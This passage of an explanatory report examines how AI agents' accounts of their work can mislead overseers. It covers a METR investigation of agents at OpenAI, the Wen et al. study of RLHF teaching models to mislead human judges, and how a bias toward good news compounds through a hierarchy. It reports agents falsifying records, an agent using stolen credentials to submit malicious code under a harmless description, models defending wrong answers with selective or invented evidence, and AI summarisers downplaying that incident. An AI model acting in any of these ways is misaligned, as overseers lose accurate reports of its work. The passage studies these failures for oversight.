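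The investigation had other limits. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could question it or repeat its runs. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so software estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the time. The estimates were usually close, but the worst in a test was off by about nine hours. The investigators also couldn't rule out subtler falsification than they had found, because their search had missed at least one case they knew about. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

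METR judges that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible without the assistants. Anyone who oversees a large hierarchy of agents is in the same position. The investigators also had advantages that a finance manager wouldn't have, including technical expertise and the knowledge that something had gone badly wrong.

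### Accounts slanted in the agent's favour

Most of the wrong answers in the interface studies were honest mistakes or errors that researchers had planted. An account can also make an agent's work look better than it was without containing any error as crude as the planted ones.

Training can produce this slant by accident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In one test, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the passage. The training barely improved the model's accuracy. But on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after.

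In a second experiment, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly write simple ones. After this training, students accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often. The model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the tests people tried. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

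The trained model also defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Checking quotes against the source would catch only the invented evidence. Withholding the verdict wouldn't help, because an assistant would still select the evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on the slant that had emerged from ordinary training. Errors that researchers plant may similarly be easier for people to catch than the errors of a model trained to please people. The models were small and are now old, and they answered questions instead of reporting on their own work, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

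In 2026, the METR investigators found a milder slant in accounts that one AI system wrote about others. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the assistant's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators saw no sign that either assistant was lying, but a reader who took the second account as an independent check would have been falsely reassured.

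A small bias toward good news compounds at each layer of a hierarchy. If every layer passes on 98% of good news and 80% of bad news, 92% of the good news reaches the top after four layers but only 41% of the bad. Adding another assistant to summarise the summaries would make this worse if it has the same bias. A list of permanent deletions that ordinary code draws from the raw record avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the agents describe their work.
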